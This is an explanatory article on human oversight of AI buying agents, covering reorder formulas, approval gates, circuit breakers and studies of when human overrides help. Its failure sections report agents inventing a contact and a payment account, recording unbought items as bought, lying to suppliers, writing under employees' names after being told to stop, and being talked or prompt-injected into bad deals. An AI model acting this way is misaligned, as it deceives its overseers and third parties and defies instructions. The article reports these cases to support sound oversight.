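# Human oversight of AI systems that place orders: limits, approvals, automatic stops, and when a person's intervention helps

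## How automated ordering works and where a person can step in

In automated ordering, software decides what a business buys, how much and when, and often sends the order to the supplier. Shops, wholesalers and factories have used it for decades because working out thousands of quantities by hand every morning is slow and expensive. An *ordering system* is any software that does this, whether it uses a fixed formula, a model trained on past sales or a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A *buying agent* is an ordering system built on a language model that can search for goods, write to suppliers and place orders by itself. Companies have been building buying agents since 2025.

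People oversee an ordering system to keep its purchases sensible. They limit its spending, approve orders before they are sent, stop the system when something looks wrong, and check its work afterwards. Oversight can also do harm, because a reviewer who blocks a correct order may leave a shelf empty. It therefore helps to understand first how the software decides how much to order.

### When to order, and how much

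As an example, an invented food wholesaler sells 20 cases of yogurt on an average day, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of 5 cases. The *lead time*, the time between placing an order and receiving the goods, is four days. This morning the warehouse has 50 cases (the *stock on hand*) and another 40 on the way (the *stock on order*). The software has to use the total of 90. If it counted only the 50, it would order the missing cases again every morning until the delivery arrived.

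The *reorder point* is the total at which it is time to buy. Syed, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Framework for Smart Inventory Replenishment*, give the standard formula:

reorder point = μL + zσ√L

Here μ is average daily demand, σ is its standard deviation, L is the lead time in days, and z is a number that reflects how much protection the business wants. The first term is what the wholesaler expects to sell while it waits, 4 × 20 = 80 cases. The second is the *safety stock*, extra cases held in case sales are higher than expected. It grows with the square root of the lead time because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. With z at 1.645, the safety stock is 1.645 × 5 × 2, or about 16 cases, which makes the reorder point 96. The wholesaler has only 90 cases, so it should order.

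How much to order depends on a second number, the *order-up-to level*, which is the total that stock on hand and on order should reach once the order is in. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, calculate it for a business that reviews its stock once per period. Today's order has to last until tomorrow's order arrives, so the level covers the lead time plus one day: 5 × 20 cases of expected sales, plus 1.645 × 5 × √5 for safety, which comes to 118. The wholesaler orders 118 − 90 = 28 cases. (A business that can order any quantity every day needs only this second number. A separate reorder point earns its place where each order carries a fixed cost, such as a delivery charge.)

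The value of z comes from the trade-off between too much stock and too little. Let p be the margin on a unit and h the cost of holding it for a day. Suppose the wholesaler considers stocking one more case, and F is the probability that the case is still there at the end of the day. The expected gain is (1 − F)p and the expected cost is Fh. The two are equal when

F = p/(p + h)

Inventory theorists call this ratio the *critical fractile*. If a case of yogurt earns $9.50 and costs $0.50 a day in refrigeration, spoilage and tied-up money, the ratio is 9.50/10 = 0.95 and z is 1.645, the value below which 95% of a normal distribution lies. If the margin falls to $2, the ratio drops to 0.80, z to 0.84 and the order-up-to level to 109. Baek and colleagues note that the rule is exactly optimal only when demand follows a normal distribution and goods arrive immediately. With a real lead time, it is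 a good approximation.

The critical fractile matters to anyone who reviews orders, because correct ordering can look like waste. At a critical fractile of 0.95, the wholesaler should have yogurt left over on about 19 evenings out of 20. A manager who cuts the order because of these leftovers makes things worse, unless the manager knows something about demand or costs that the formula leaves out.

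Baek and colleagues cap each order from the formula at one period's average demand plus a safety margin. For the yogurt, that is 20 + 1.645 × 5, or about 28 cases, so today's order just fits. If somebody forgets to enter the 40 cases on order, the total looks like 50 instead of 90, and the uncapped formula gives 68 cases. The cap keeps the order at 28 even if nobody notices the missing entry.

### One purchase order, from request to payment

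The 28 cases begin as a request for a certain quantity of a product from a particular supplier. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes supermarket operations in which procurement staff do this step by hand. They reconcile stock reports, forecasts, lead times and the supplier's minimum quantities, then write a *purchase order*, a document that commits the buyer to buy stated goods at a stated price. A category manager reviews and approves the order, and staff send it by email, phone or supplier portal.

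The supplier then replies, often with changes to the order. It may confirm 20 cases instead of 28, propose another delivery slot or report a new price, and somebody has to update the order and the stock records to match. On delivery, warehouse staff count the cases and record them, which moves them from stock on order to stock on hand. The accounts department compares the supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and pays if the three agree.

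That last comparison catches a supplier who bills for 28 cases and delivers 20, but it doesn't catch an error in the order itself. If the software orders 280 cases by mistake, the order, the delivery and the invoice will all show 280, and the payment will go through.

A wrong purchase therefore has to be noticed before the *commitment point*, the moment after which the buyer can no longer cancel the order for free. The contract and the supplier's usual practice determine when that is, and the software can't change it. One supplier may treat an order as binding on receipt, another on confirmation, and a third may accept cancellations until the truck is loaded. The invented wholesaler can cancel for free for two hours after sending an order, so the commitment point for its yogurt comes after approval and sending but well before delivery, invoice and payment.

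When software takes over ordering, the sequence of steps needs care. *Flowr* is a design for a set of language-model agents that its developers tried out with a large supermarket chain. One agent drafts purchase orders and another sends them to suppliers. Bandara and colleagues write that no supplier order is confirmed without a person's validation, but also that drafts pass to the sending agent and the human manager "simultaneously". Both statements can be true only if the sending agent waits for the manager's approval. Anyone assessing a real system should check that it does, because otherwise an order could go out before the manager has approved it.

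### What each kind of system may decide

A fixed-rule system calculates when to buy and how much, using formulas like those above. People choose the product, the supplier and the settings. Most of the system's errors come from incorrect inputs, and anyone can reproduce its answer with a calculator.

A machine-learning system decides the same two things but works out its own rule from past data. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system at Amazon and reports tests in simulation and in live use. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network at the Chinese company Alibaba that takes in 190 figures about a product, including upcoming promotions and recent demand, and produces a target stock level. The order is that target minus total stock, or zero if stock already exceeds the target. This is the order-up-to rule with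 a learned target instead of a calculated one. The design was partly meant to prevent mistakes such as a large order for a product with plenty in the warehouse. Alibaba aims to retrain the network about every six weeks, so a planner who has learned how it behaves in March may find that its behavior has changed by May.

Even when such a network performs badly, it can only output a quantity of a known product. A buying agent can take many more kinds of action. The procurement agent in *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a worked scenario rather than a deployed product, can search approved catalogs, retrieve contract data, compare quotes, draft purchase orders and write to vendors. The agents in *Flowr* also choose between suppliers based on price, quality history and reliability, and negotiate delivery slots. A check on quantities alone would therefore miss an order placed with the wrong supplier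 or on bad terms. Some systems combine these approaches. In the InventoryBench experiment of Baek and colleagues, a language model received the formula's recommendation and could change it.

Software sets a large share of order quantities without a person. Xie and colleagues, several of whom work for Alibaba, report that by October 2025 the network was setting replenishment for every product that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall shopping site. This covers more than 100,000 products across about 20 warehouses, or over a million separate stock decisions to keep up to date. These figures count the quantities the software sets, not the orders that go out without human review. The clearest recent case of automated purchasing with limited review is DoorDash, the American delivery company. PYMNTS's *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI*, a trade-press report from December 2026, says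 that software from the startup Atomic automates 90% of purchasing for DoorDash's DashMart stores, and that employees handle the exceptions the software flags.

Companies are more cautious about agents that do more than set quantities. In November 2026, GrubMarket, which sells software to food distributors, introduced an agent that drafts purchase orders from supplier documents. Staff can review each draft before creating an order, according to EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders*. Walmart (2025) wrote in a statement on its AI agent strategy that people and AI working as a team is often the most effective approach, and that it was still weighing which actions need human approval. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Dynatrace, which found that people in large enterprises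 verify 69% of agents' decisions and that about half of agent projects there are still pilots or proofs of concept. These figures come from a vendor and cover all kinds of agents, so they are at best a rough guide to purchasing.

### Three positions for a person

A person can approve each order before it goes out. The software prepares the order and holds it at an *approval gate* until someone accepts, changes or refuses it. Changing or refusing an order is an *override*. This arrangement is older than language models. In the supermarket chain studied in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, software recommended orders and store managers could depart from its recommendations.

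A person can instead let orders go out by default and watch them, cancelling any that look wrong or halting the whole system. A *circuit breaker* halts the system automatically when a measured quantity, such as hourly spending, passes a set level. How much either can prevent depends on the commitment point, when an order becomes binding on the buyer. If orders bind at once, stopping the system only prevents later bad orders.

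A person can instead set the rules and audit orders afterwards. The rules include *hard limits*, which software outside the AI model enforces. The model cannot change these limits or negotiate exceptions to them. The auditor reads a sample of past orders, usually too late to recover the money spent on them, and uses the findings to correct the rules.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil use a slightly different classification. They sort agents into five levels by how much the organization lets them do, regardless of what they are capable of. At the "eyes on" level, people supervise, and actions need approval, a way to reverse them or some means of limiting the harm. At "mind on", people set goals and constraints but no longer check individual steps. At "mind off", they set only policies. The authors expect most real applications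 to stay at "eyes on" or below. If the report is right, purchasing at DashMart already looks closer to "mind on".

For purchasing, though, "eyes on" is worth splitting into approving and watching, which differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the reviewer is at lunch, the yogurt order waits if it needs approval, and the wholesaler may run out, whereas an order that is only being watched goes through even if it is wrong. A business more concerned about empty shelves than surplus stock has a reason to prefer watching, provided it can still cancel orders.

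Few companies oversee every order in the same way. Rules and an audit cover most orders, and a person reviews a few. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes a common pattern in which the agent runs alone until a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible action or low confidence, and then stops and asks a person. DashMart's flagging of exceptions appears to follow this pattern.

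### The wholesaler's numbers

The hypothetical wholesaler uses an AI buying agent to do its purchasing. The wholesaler's *catch rate* is the share of wrong orders that a reviewer stops, out of all the wrong orders the reviewer is shown.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Orders the agent places in an eight-hour day | 1,000 |
| Average value of an order | $800 |
| Wrong orders per day | 5 |
| Average loss on a wrong order | $400 |
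| Free cancellation | 2 hours after sending |
| Time and cost of one review | 3 minutes, $2 |
| Catch rate | 60% |

The agent commits $800,000 a day. If orders are spread evenly, that is 125 orders and $100,000 an hour. One order in 200 is wrong, and without oversight these errors cost $2,000 a day.

Having a person approve every order leaves the wholesaler $800 a day worse off than leaving the agent alone. The day's thousand reviews take 50 hours, which is full-time work for seven people, and cost $2,000. The reviewers stop three of the five wrong orders, which saves $1,200. This generously assumes that they never block a good order.

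A reviewer can read 160 orders a day. If those orders are picked at random, 0.8 of them are wrong on average, and the reviewer stops about 0.5 wrong orders a day. This saves $192 and costs $320, so random review loses money here at any scale. Review pays off only for orders that are more likely than average to be wrong, or that would lose more than average if they were.

The wholesaler can cancel an order for free within two hours of sending it. After the first two hours of the day, about 250 orders worth $200,000 are always open to free cancellation, so reviewers could check orders that have already gone out without delaying any. But the window for an order sent five minutes before closing runs until almost two hours after closing, and if the reviewers leave when the agent stops, nobody is there to cancel it.

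## How AI buyers go wrong and the sign each error leaves

The wholesaler's reviewers save money only if they look at orders that are likely to be wrong, so they need to know what a wrong order looks like. An AI buyer's mistake usually has a cause, such as a missing record or a bad stock count, that keeps producing wrong orders until somebody corrects it, whereas a clerk's typing mistake spoils one order.

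Most of the documented cases come from small experiments whose organizers were looking for failures, so they are good evidence of how buying agents fail but not of how often. Many of these experiments also used models that are now old, and newer ones may make fewer errors.

### Lost records and missing facts

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that gives AI agents real businesses to run, opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026. Human baristas make the coffee, and an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini, does nearly everything else, including the purchasing. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists orders for 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, four first-aid kits, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. Some days Mona bought far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches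 off the menu.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Brooks that the likely cause was the model's limited *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once. When past orders drop out of the window, the agent no longer has any trace of them. The same error occurred in the yogurt example, where somebody didn't count the 40 cases already on the way, but the agent can repeat it every day.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent loses track of everything on order. The warehouse has 50 cases this morning, the 40 on the way will arrive in two days, and each morning the agent orders up to 118 while counting only what is in the building. It orders 68 cases today, 88 tomorrow, then 68 and 88 again. That makes 312 cases in four days, and the correct figure is 88. The first oversized delivery arrives on the fifth morning, so the warehouse staff see nothing odd until the wholesaler has ordered 11 days'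 worth of surplus yogurt. (The cap on single orders described earlier would have held the total to 112.)

The problem is visible much sooner in the purchasing records. By the second morning the wholesaler has 196 cases on order, although it expects to sell only 80 during the lead time. Anyone can compare those two figures without knowing anything about the model.

The café's agent left similar traces. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables within 48 hours, wasting $106 in delivery fees. The sum is trivial, but the repeated orders are easy to spot. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the software developer Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that after a mistake, the agent often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. Counting cancellations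 per supplier would reveal this. Willison objects that the suppliers never agreed to take part in the experiment, and he wants a person to check an agent's outgoing actions when they affect other people. His objection also matters for the accounting, because the supplier's wasted time never appears in the café's books.

Missed deadlines are harder to catch. According to PYMNTS, the agent missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and then placed expensive emergency orders through a grocery delivery service. An approval gate can't catch a missed order because there is nothing to approve. A person or other software has to know when orders are due and notice when one is missing.

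Other purchases at the café went wrong because the agent lacked a fact about the place. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) recounts that it also booked a 5 a.m. Sunday delivery for a driver who had no key or door code. A longer memory wouldn't have prevented these errors unless someone had first recorded the missing facts, such as the lack of a stove.

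These orders stand out because they are often for products the business has never bought. The baristas spotted them easily. Farrant (2026) reports in *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* that one barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, set up a "wall of shame" for the needless purchases, including ten liters of oil and nine of coconut milk. By then the café had paid for them. The baristas could have caught the eggs beforehand if new products had required their approval.

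An agent's own notes are weak evidence of what it has bought, because they can be false. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 journalists at *Fortune* sent dozens of requests at once to Vendo, another Andon Labs agent. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before the event. A supplier's confirmation number is better evidence, since the agent can't produce a genuine one without placing the order.

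An agent can also lose track of rules kept in its notes. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, an agent at the company's San Francisco shop, Andon Market, forgot a policy it had written. That policy concerned staff, but a spending rule stored the same way would be no safer, which is one reason to put hard limits outside the model.

The café's AI agent signed a three-year electricity contract, according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*. This may be the café's longest commitment, and nobody seems to have called it a mistake. A long contract may well have been the cheapest, but Brooks notes that it is unclear how long the experiment will last. A check on the size of each payment would miss this risk, which comes from the contract's length.

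The café has lost money. By May 11 it had made more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget that Brooks puts at just over $21,000. Much of the spending went on one-time setup costs. In June a screen on the wall showed that the balance had fallen from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) to 18,486. In November the café still wasn't making a profit. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten customer purchases on most days, and on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the takings. With so few customers, the café would probably lose money even if every order the agent placed were perfect, so its balance is a poor measure of the agent's purchasing.

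By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT 5.5 to compare the two. Grzelczak said the agent now double-checked the stock down to the box. But on the day Nextgov/FCW visited, it had ordered no cinnamon buns, and most of the menu was unavailable. One visit isn't enough to tell which model buys better, but it suggests watching for shortages after a change of model, even if the old problem was too much stock.

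### People who talk the agent into a bad deal

In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran an experiment called Project Vend, in which a Claude agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. During the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke. Others followed, and the agent began stocking what it called "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without researching them. Anthropic reports that the shop's steepest loss came when the agent bought a large number of metal cubes and then offered them for less than it had paid.

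The purchase was bad because of the selling price, so the sign of this error is the margin, which software can calculate before the order goes out. Checking the purchase orders alone would not have found the error, because the cubes were real, customers wanted them, and the supplier's price may have been fair.

Employees also persuaded the agent to give them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic staff 25% off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it said it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to such requests. A supervisor therefore can't treat the agent's promise to stop doing something as evidence that it has stopped.

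It also invented facts. It described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Checking names and account numbers against the company's own records would expose both inventions.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It could not pay by itself, so every purchase involved a person. Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared, but several things changed at once, so it is hard to say how much the newer models contributed. Anthropic counts the compulsory procedures among the changes that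 helped most.

The agent remained easy to mislead. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The engineer would buy the onions directly, and the two sides would settle the difference between the fixed price and the market price. The agent and a second Claude agent that supervised it were ready to go ahead with 400 pounds at $0.65, or $260. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. A spending limit would not have stopped a $260 deal. The warning sign was that the shop was agreeing to bet on a price and would not receive any onions.

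Anthropic then gave the agent to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where reporters tested the setups from both phases. *Journal* columnist Joanna Stern described the results in December 2025. Within days, the reporters had persuaded the first version to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 they had talked it into buying for marketing. It also bought a live fish. The second version, which had a supervising agent, resisted for longer. A reporter then presented forged company papers stating that the business existed partly for the staff's enjoyment and that its board had suspended the supervisor's powers. Both agents accepted the papers, and everything became free again. The shop ended more than $1,000 in debt.

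The agents found the forged document plausible and acted on it because they had no independent way to check who was in charge. A careful human buyer might have phoned a board member. Software can do something similar by looking up each person's authority in a register that the requester can't edit.

Vendo did better against a similar trick by the *Fortune* journalists. It rejected a hotel letter that one editor had forged using Claude, with letterhead and the names of senior staff. Lichtenberg doesn't name the model behind Vendo. The letter also seems to have supported a request for goods the agent had already refused, such as firearms or edible insects, which are easy to turn down. A forged message that raises the wholesaler's yogurt order to 500 cases because "the director approved a promotion" would be a harder test, since businesses do run promotions.

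### Sellers who shape the agent's choice

Suppliers have a stronger motive than curious colleagues to mislead the agent, because they profit when it chooses badly. They also write much of what it reads. Microsoft researchers studied this problem in late 2025 with Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which AI agents bought goods and services for customers from other AI agents. When the buyers could easily find the right sellers, the strongest models came close to the best possible result, but they did worse as the market grew.

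All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received. Answering quickly gave a seller an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. Even without deceit, a supplier with fast software would win orders over a better supplier whose staff take a few hours to answer emails.

Some sellers in the simulation cheated by claiming false credentials, inventing popularity, or hiding instructions to the buying agent in their sales text, a technique known as *prompt injection*. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attempts. Injected instructions led GPT-4o and some small open models to send all their payments to the cheating sellers. These models are now old and their successors may resist better, but a buyer should test the model it uses.

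An agent that habitually takes the first offer could cost the wholesaler a lot without a reviewer noticing. Suppose it does so on 100 of its 1,000 daily orders, and the first offer is on average 2% more expensive than the best one. On $800 orders, the difference is $16 each, or $1,600 a day, compared with $2,000 for the wholesaler's five plainly wrong orders. A reviewer who opens one of the 100 orders sees the right product in the right quantity at a believable price, and approves it.

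The sign is visible only across many orders. The first bidder wins too often, the price paid is regularly above the lowest comparable quote, or one supplier's share of orders jumps without a change in its prices. To see this, the wholesaler has to keep the losing quotes as well as the winning ones, and record the sequence in which they arrived.

Agents can also deceive outsiders. Brooks reports that in a vending-machine simulation by Andon Labs, an agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to gain leverage. In Stockholm, according to PYMNTS, the café's agent wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name, and after staff told it to stop, it wrote again under another employee's name. A purchase order obtained through a lie looks normal and may show an excellent price, so only someone who reads the agent's outgoing messages will find the lie.

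### Wrong stock counts

Even a perfect agent orders badly if its stock figures are wrong. In 2026 Starbucks scrapped an AI tool that counted the stock in its coffee shops, after a full national rollout. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* that NomadGo, the 30-person startup that built it, learned of the decision on April 3. Such a tool doesn't buy anything, but its counts can feed every later order, and thousands of shops using the same tool can all receive the same kind of error at once.

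The effect of a counting error depends on its direction. If a count is too low, the system orders too much, and staff notice when the delivery won't fit on the shelf. For instance, if the tool misses all 50 cases of the wholesaler's yogurt, the next order is 78 cases instead of 28. A correct count the next day lets the system reduce its following orders, which limits the damage.

A count that is too high does damage that is harder to notice. Suppose the records show 40 cases of yogurt that do not exist. The system still orders enough to bring the recorded total to 118, but the true total is only 78. That has to cover five days of demand, so the wholesaler can sell about 16 cases a day instead of 20. The shelf is empty every evening, and at a margin of $9.50 a case, the lost sales cost about $42 a day.

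The error grows if the system learns from sales. It records 16 cases sold, lowers its estimate of demand, and cuts its target to about 98. Because 40 of those cases exist only in its records, the actual stock is 58, enough to sell fewer than 12 a day. The system then lowers its target again. If nobody recounts the stock, this continues until the system stops ordering yogurt, with its records still showing 40 cases when there are none.

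Each order in this sequence follows correctly from the figures and is smaller than the last, so a reviewer watching for excessive purchases has no reason to stop any of them. The sign of this error is a product that the records show in stock but that customers have stopped buying. Someone then has to count what is on the shelf, because an approval screen displays the same false figure.

### Orders that lean toward the average

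Language models can also misjudge quantities even when all their information is correct. *AIM-Bench*, a set of tests from 2025, had models act as inventory managers and found biases like those of human managers, though their strength varied by model. One is the *pull to center*, a tendency to order an amount between average demand and the best quantity.

For the yogurt, average demand over the five days is 100 cases and the best level is 118. An agent that goes only halfway from the average to the best level orders up to 109, which would be almost exactly right if a case earned $2 instead of $9.50. The risk of running short rises from one day in 20 to about one in five, and by the formula, the mistake costs about $6 a day.

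That costs little for one product but a lot across several thousand. It is also hard to notice, because 109 looks more moderate than 118, and a manager who dislikes leftovers may prefer it. The sign is a shortage rate well above the one the business chose. If the target is one day in 20, it takes weeks of records to distinguish a biased agent from bad luck on any one product, but pooling many products gives a much quicker answer. A reviewer can also compare each of the agent's orders with the formula's answer and check whether the differences mostly point the same way.

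### Small changes that become large swings

A different error makes orders vary too much. In the *bullwhip effect*, small changes in demand become larger and larger swings in orders as they pass from shop to wholesaler to manufacturer. Even a sensible buyer can cause this by using an ordinary ordering rule with a forecast that changes sharply.

Suppose the wholesaler's software uses the latest day's sales as its forecast for every coming day. Sales have been steady at 20 cases a day and then rise to 22. The software orders 22 cases to replace those sold, plus 5 × 2 = 10 cases to raise its order-up-to level, which covers five days. The total order is 32. If the supplier uses the same rule and lead time, its own demand jumps from 20 to 32, and it orders 32 + 5 × 12 = 92.

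| Day | Customers buy | Wholesaler orders | Supplier orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 32 | 92 |
| 3 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 4 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 5 | 22 | 22 | 16 |
| 6 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

When customers wanted two more cases a day, the supplier's order rose by 72 cases and then fell to zero for two days. Each stage multiplies the change by six, once for the goods it has to replace and five times for the days it has to cover. A manufacturer one step further up would therefore order 452 cases on day 2.

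A forecast that changes more slowly removes most of this. If both companies average the last ten days, the wholesaler's forecast rises only to 20.2. The wholesaler orders 23 cases, and the supplier orders 24 or 25. However, both companies also respond more slowly when demand really has changed.

Management teachers have long demonstrated the effect with the *beer distribution game*, in which four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory, and each sees only the orders from the next player down the chain. John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 1989 that players paid too little attention to goods already on order, so they ordered again before the first delivery arrived. Petersson believes the café's agent made the same mistake.

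*AIM-Bench* also found the bullwhip effect in language models. It tested two remedies, prompting the models to reflect on their decisions and letting the stages of the supply chain share information. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how strongly a current model would overreact. A business can check for overreaction by comparing how much orders vary from day to day with how much sales vary. Some extra variation is normal, especially where a business orders by the truckload. If sales move by 10% and orders by 60%, as the wholesaler's did here, somebody should look at the forecast.

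A circuit breaker on total spending may trip on a surge like the order for 92 cases, but it would trip the same way whether the buyer overreacted or demand really rose. It also wouldn't trip during the two days of zero orders that follow, though these can harm the supplier just as much.

### Errors, signs and safeguards

| Error | How fast the loss grows | Visible sign | Safeguard that could catch it |
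|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loses track of open orders | With every order, before the first surplus arrives | Far more on order than the business will sell in the lead time; repeated orders to one supplier | Order records outside the model; hard limit; circuit breaker |
| Agent lacks a fact about the business | One purchase at a time | A product the business has never bought | Approval gate for new products |
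| Agent misses a deadline | Within a day for fresh food | No order when one was due | Alarm for missing orders |
| Agent signs an unsuitable contract | Slowly, possibly for years | Long duration or unusual terms | Approval gate for contracts |
| People mislead the agent | Within days | Sales below cost; authority that appears only in a message | Margin check; independent register of who may approve what |
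| Agent favors the first or most persuasive seller | A little on many orders | Prices above the best quote; sudden shift toward one supplier | Audit of all quotes; approved supplier list |
| Stock count is too low | With the next order | Deliveries that do not fit on the shelf | Hard limit on quantity; recount |
| Stock count is too high | Over days, then faster if forecasts follow sales | Stock on record but few or no sales | Recount at the shelf |
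| Orders lean toward average demand | A few dollars a day per product | More shortages than the business planned for | Audit against the formula |
| Orders overreact to changes in demand | Within one or two orders | Orders vary far more than sales | Smoother forecast; hard limit on quantity |

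## Which orders people improve and which they make worse

Changing a suspicious order helps only if the person chooses a better quantity than the software did. This is hard to check because a business sees only the result of the order it placed. The best evidence comes from companies that used their staff's quantities in some places and the software's in others, or that recorded both and compared them with what customers bought.

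### New products and old ones

An American car-parts retailer used software to flag products that sold too poorly to justify their shelf space. The company's buyers could overrule the software and keep a product, and they did so 71.24% of the time, according to *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022). The company wanted to know whether the buyers had information that the software lacked or were just reluctant to take its advice.

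Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, describe a company's 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products. For each flagged product, the company ignored the buyers' decisions in about 15% of stores, chosen at random, and followed them in the rest. Since the same product stayed on the shelf in some stores and disappeared from others, differences between products can't explain the result.

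The buyers' overrides reduced the profitability of the flagged products by 5.77%. For products new to the market, however, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*. The overall result was negative because the great majority of car parts are for established or declining products.

The buyers may have done poorly on older parts because they saw too few sales to tell a slow-selling part from one that no longer sells. The retailer sells through its stock only about once a year, so a buyer looking at one part in one store may see a single sale in twelve months, or none. The software could use the part's full sales history, the local weather and the number of cars registered nearby that the part fits.

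A new part has no sales history, but the buyers could learn about demand for it from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually goes to a dealer for repairs, and the dealer gets parts from the original manufacturer, so manufacturers learn which new parts are in demand before the retailer does. In interviews, buyers told Kesavan and Kushwaha that they often talked to suppliers about demand for new parts.

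The experiment shows that keeping new products helped, but it doesn't prove that the suppliers' information was the reason. Perhaps the software removed new products too early, in which case a rule against removing any product in its first year would have worked as well as the buyers did. A company could test such a rule cheaply before relying on its buyers' contacts.

The overall effect of overrides depends on the mix of products. If new products bring in 5% of the profit on flagged goods, the overrides on them add 0.05 × 23, or 1.15%, to the total. For the overall loss to be 5.77%, overrides on older products must reduce total profit by about 6.9%. The retailer would then have gained 1.15% by accepting overrides only on new products.

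### Costs the software leaves out

People can also improve an order when the software works toward an incomplete goal. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues studied 19,417 combinations of product and store in five supermarkets for *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*. They found that store managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The software did not account for the work of unpacking and shelving a delivery, or for the extra sales a store can make by keeping its shelves fuller.

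Suppose the wholesaler's software orders 300 cases of canned beans for Friday, when the warehouse is already at its limit. Staff can unload 60 cases an hour, so the delivery would take five hours of overtime and cost $150. A manager moves it three days earlier, to Tuesday, when staff have time to unload it. The extra storage costs $0.05 a case per day, or $45 in total, so the change saves $105. The software's formula leaves out overtime, so by its measure the change would appear to lose $45.

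The same change would be a mistake for yogurt, because three extra days of storage at $0.50 a case per day would cost $450, three times the cost of the overtime.

Van Donselaar and colleagues inferred the managers' reasons from the kinds of products the managers moved, using features such as case size relative to average sales and the product's shelf space. They did not test these reasons in an experiment. They then wrote a rule that imitated the managers, and it spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same amount of stock. So once a company understands why an override works, it may be able to build the reason into the software instead of relying on someone to make the change each time.

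Staff may also override a recommendation to save themselves effort at the company's expense. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where software recommended a box for each customer's order. The software ignored that some goods fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box. Other workers chose a larger one, possibly because it was easier to pack. When Alibaba changed its recommendations for the orders that workers were likely to overrule, overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

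Moving an order to another day can therefore help or hurt. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, store managers kept postponing orders that the software recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none. Bias is a likely cause, according to the study. To distinguish such changes from the supermarket managers' useful ones, an auditor has to ask which cost each change avoided.

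### Empty shelves that look like weak demand

If a shop's shelf is empty for part of the day, its sales records understate what customers wanted. *Censorship bias* is the tendency to treat those sales as total demand.

Suppose customers want 20 cases of the wholesaler's yogurt every day, but it ran out at noon on two of the last five days. The records show sales of 20, 20, 20, 10 and 10 cases. A manager who averages them gets 16 cases a day, concludes that the order-up-to level should be 5 × 16 + 18 = 98 cases instead of 118, and cuts today's order by 20. The 98 cases have to cover five days in which customers will want about 100, so the risk of running out rises from 5% to about 57%. If the yogurt does run out, the records will show another day of low sales, which will look like a reason to cut again.

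When a product runs out, good software estimates the lost sales from how fast it was selling beforehand. If 10 cases sold in half a day before the product ran out, the software estimates that 20 would have sold in a full day. A manager who looks only at the daily totals will think the software's order is too large.

In *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, Özdemir and Tenhiälä looked for this bias in 20,787 ordering decisions on packaged meat and ready-made meals in three stores of an upmarket European chain. In each store, one employee per product group confirmed or changed the software's proposals.

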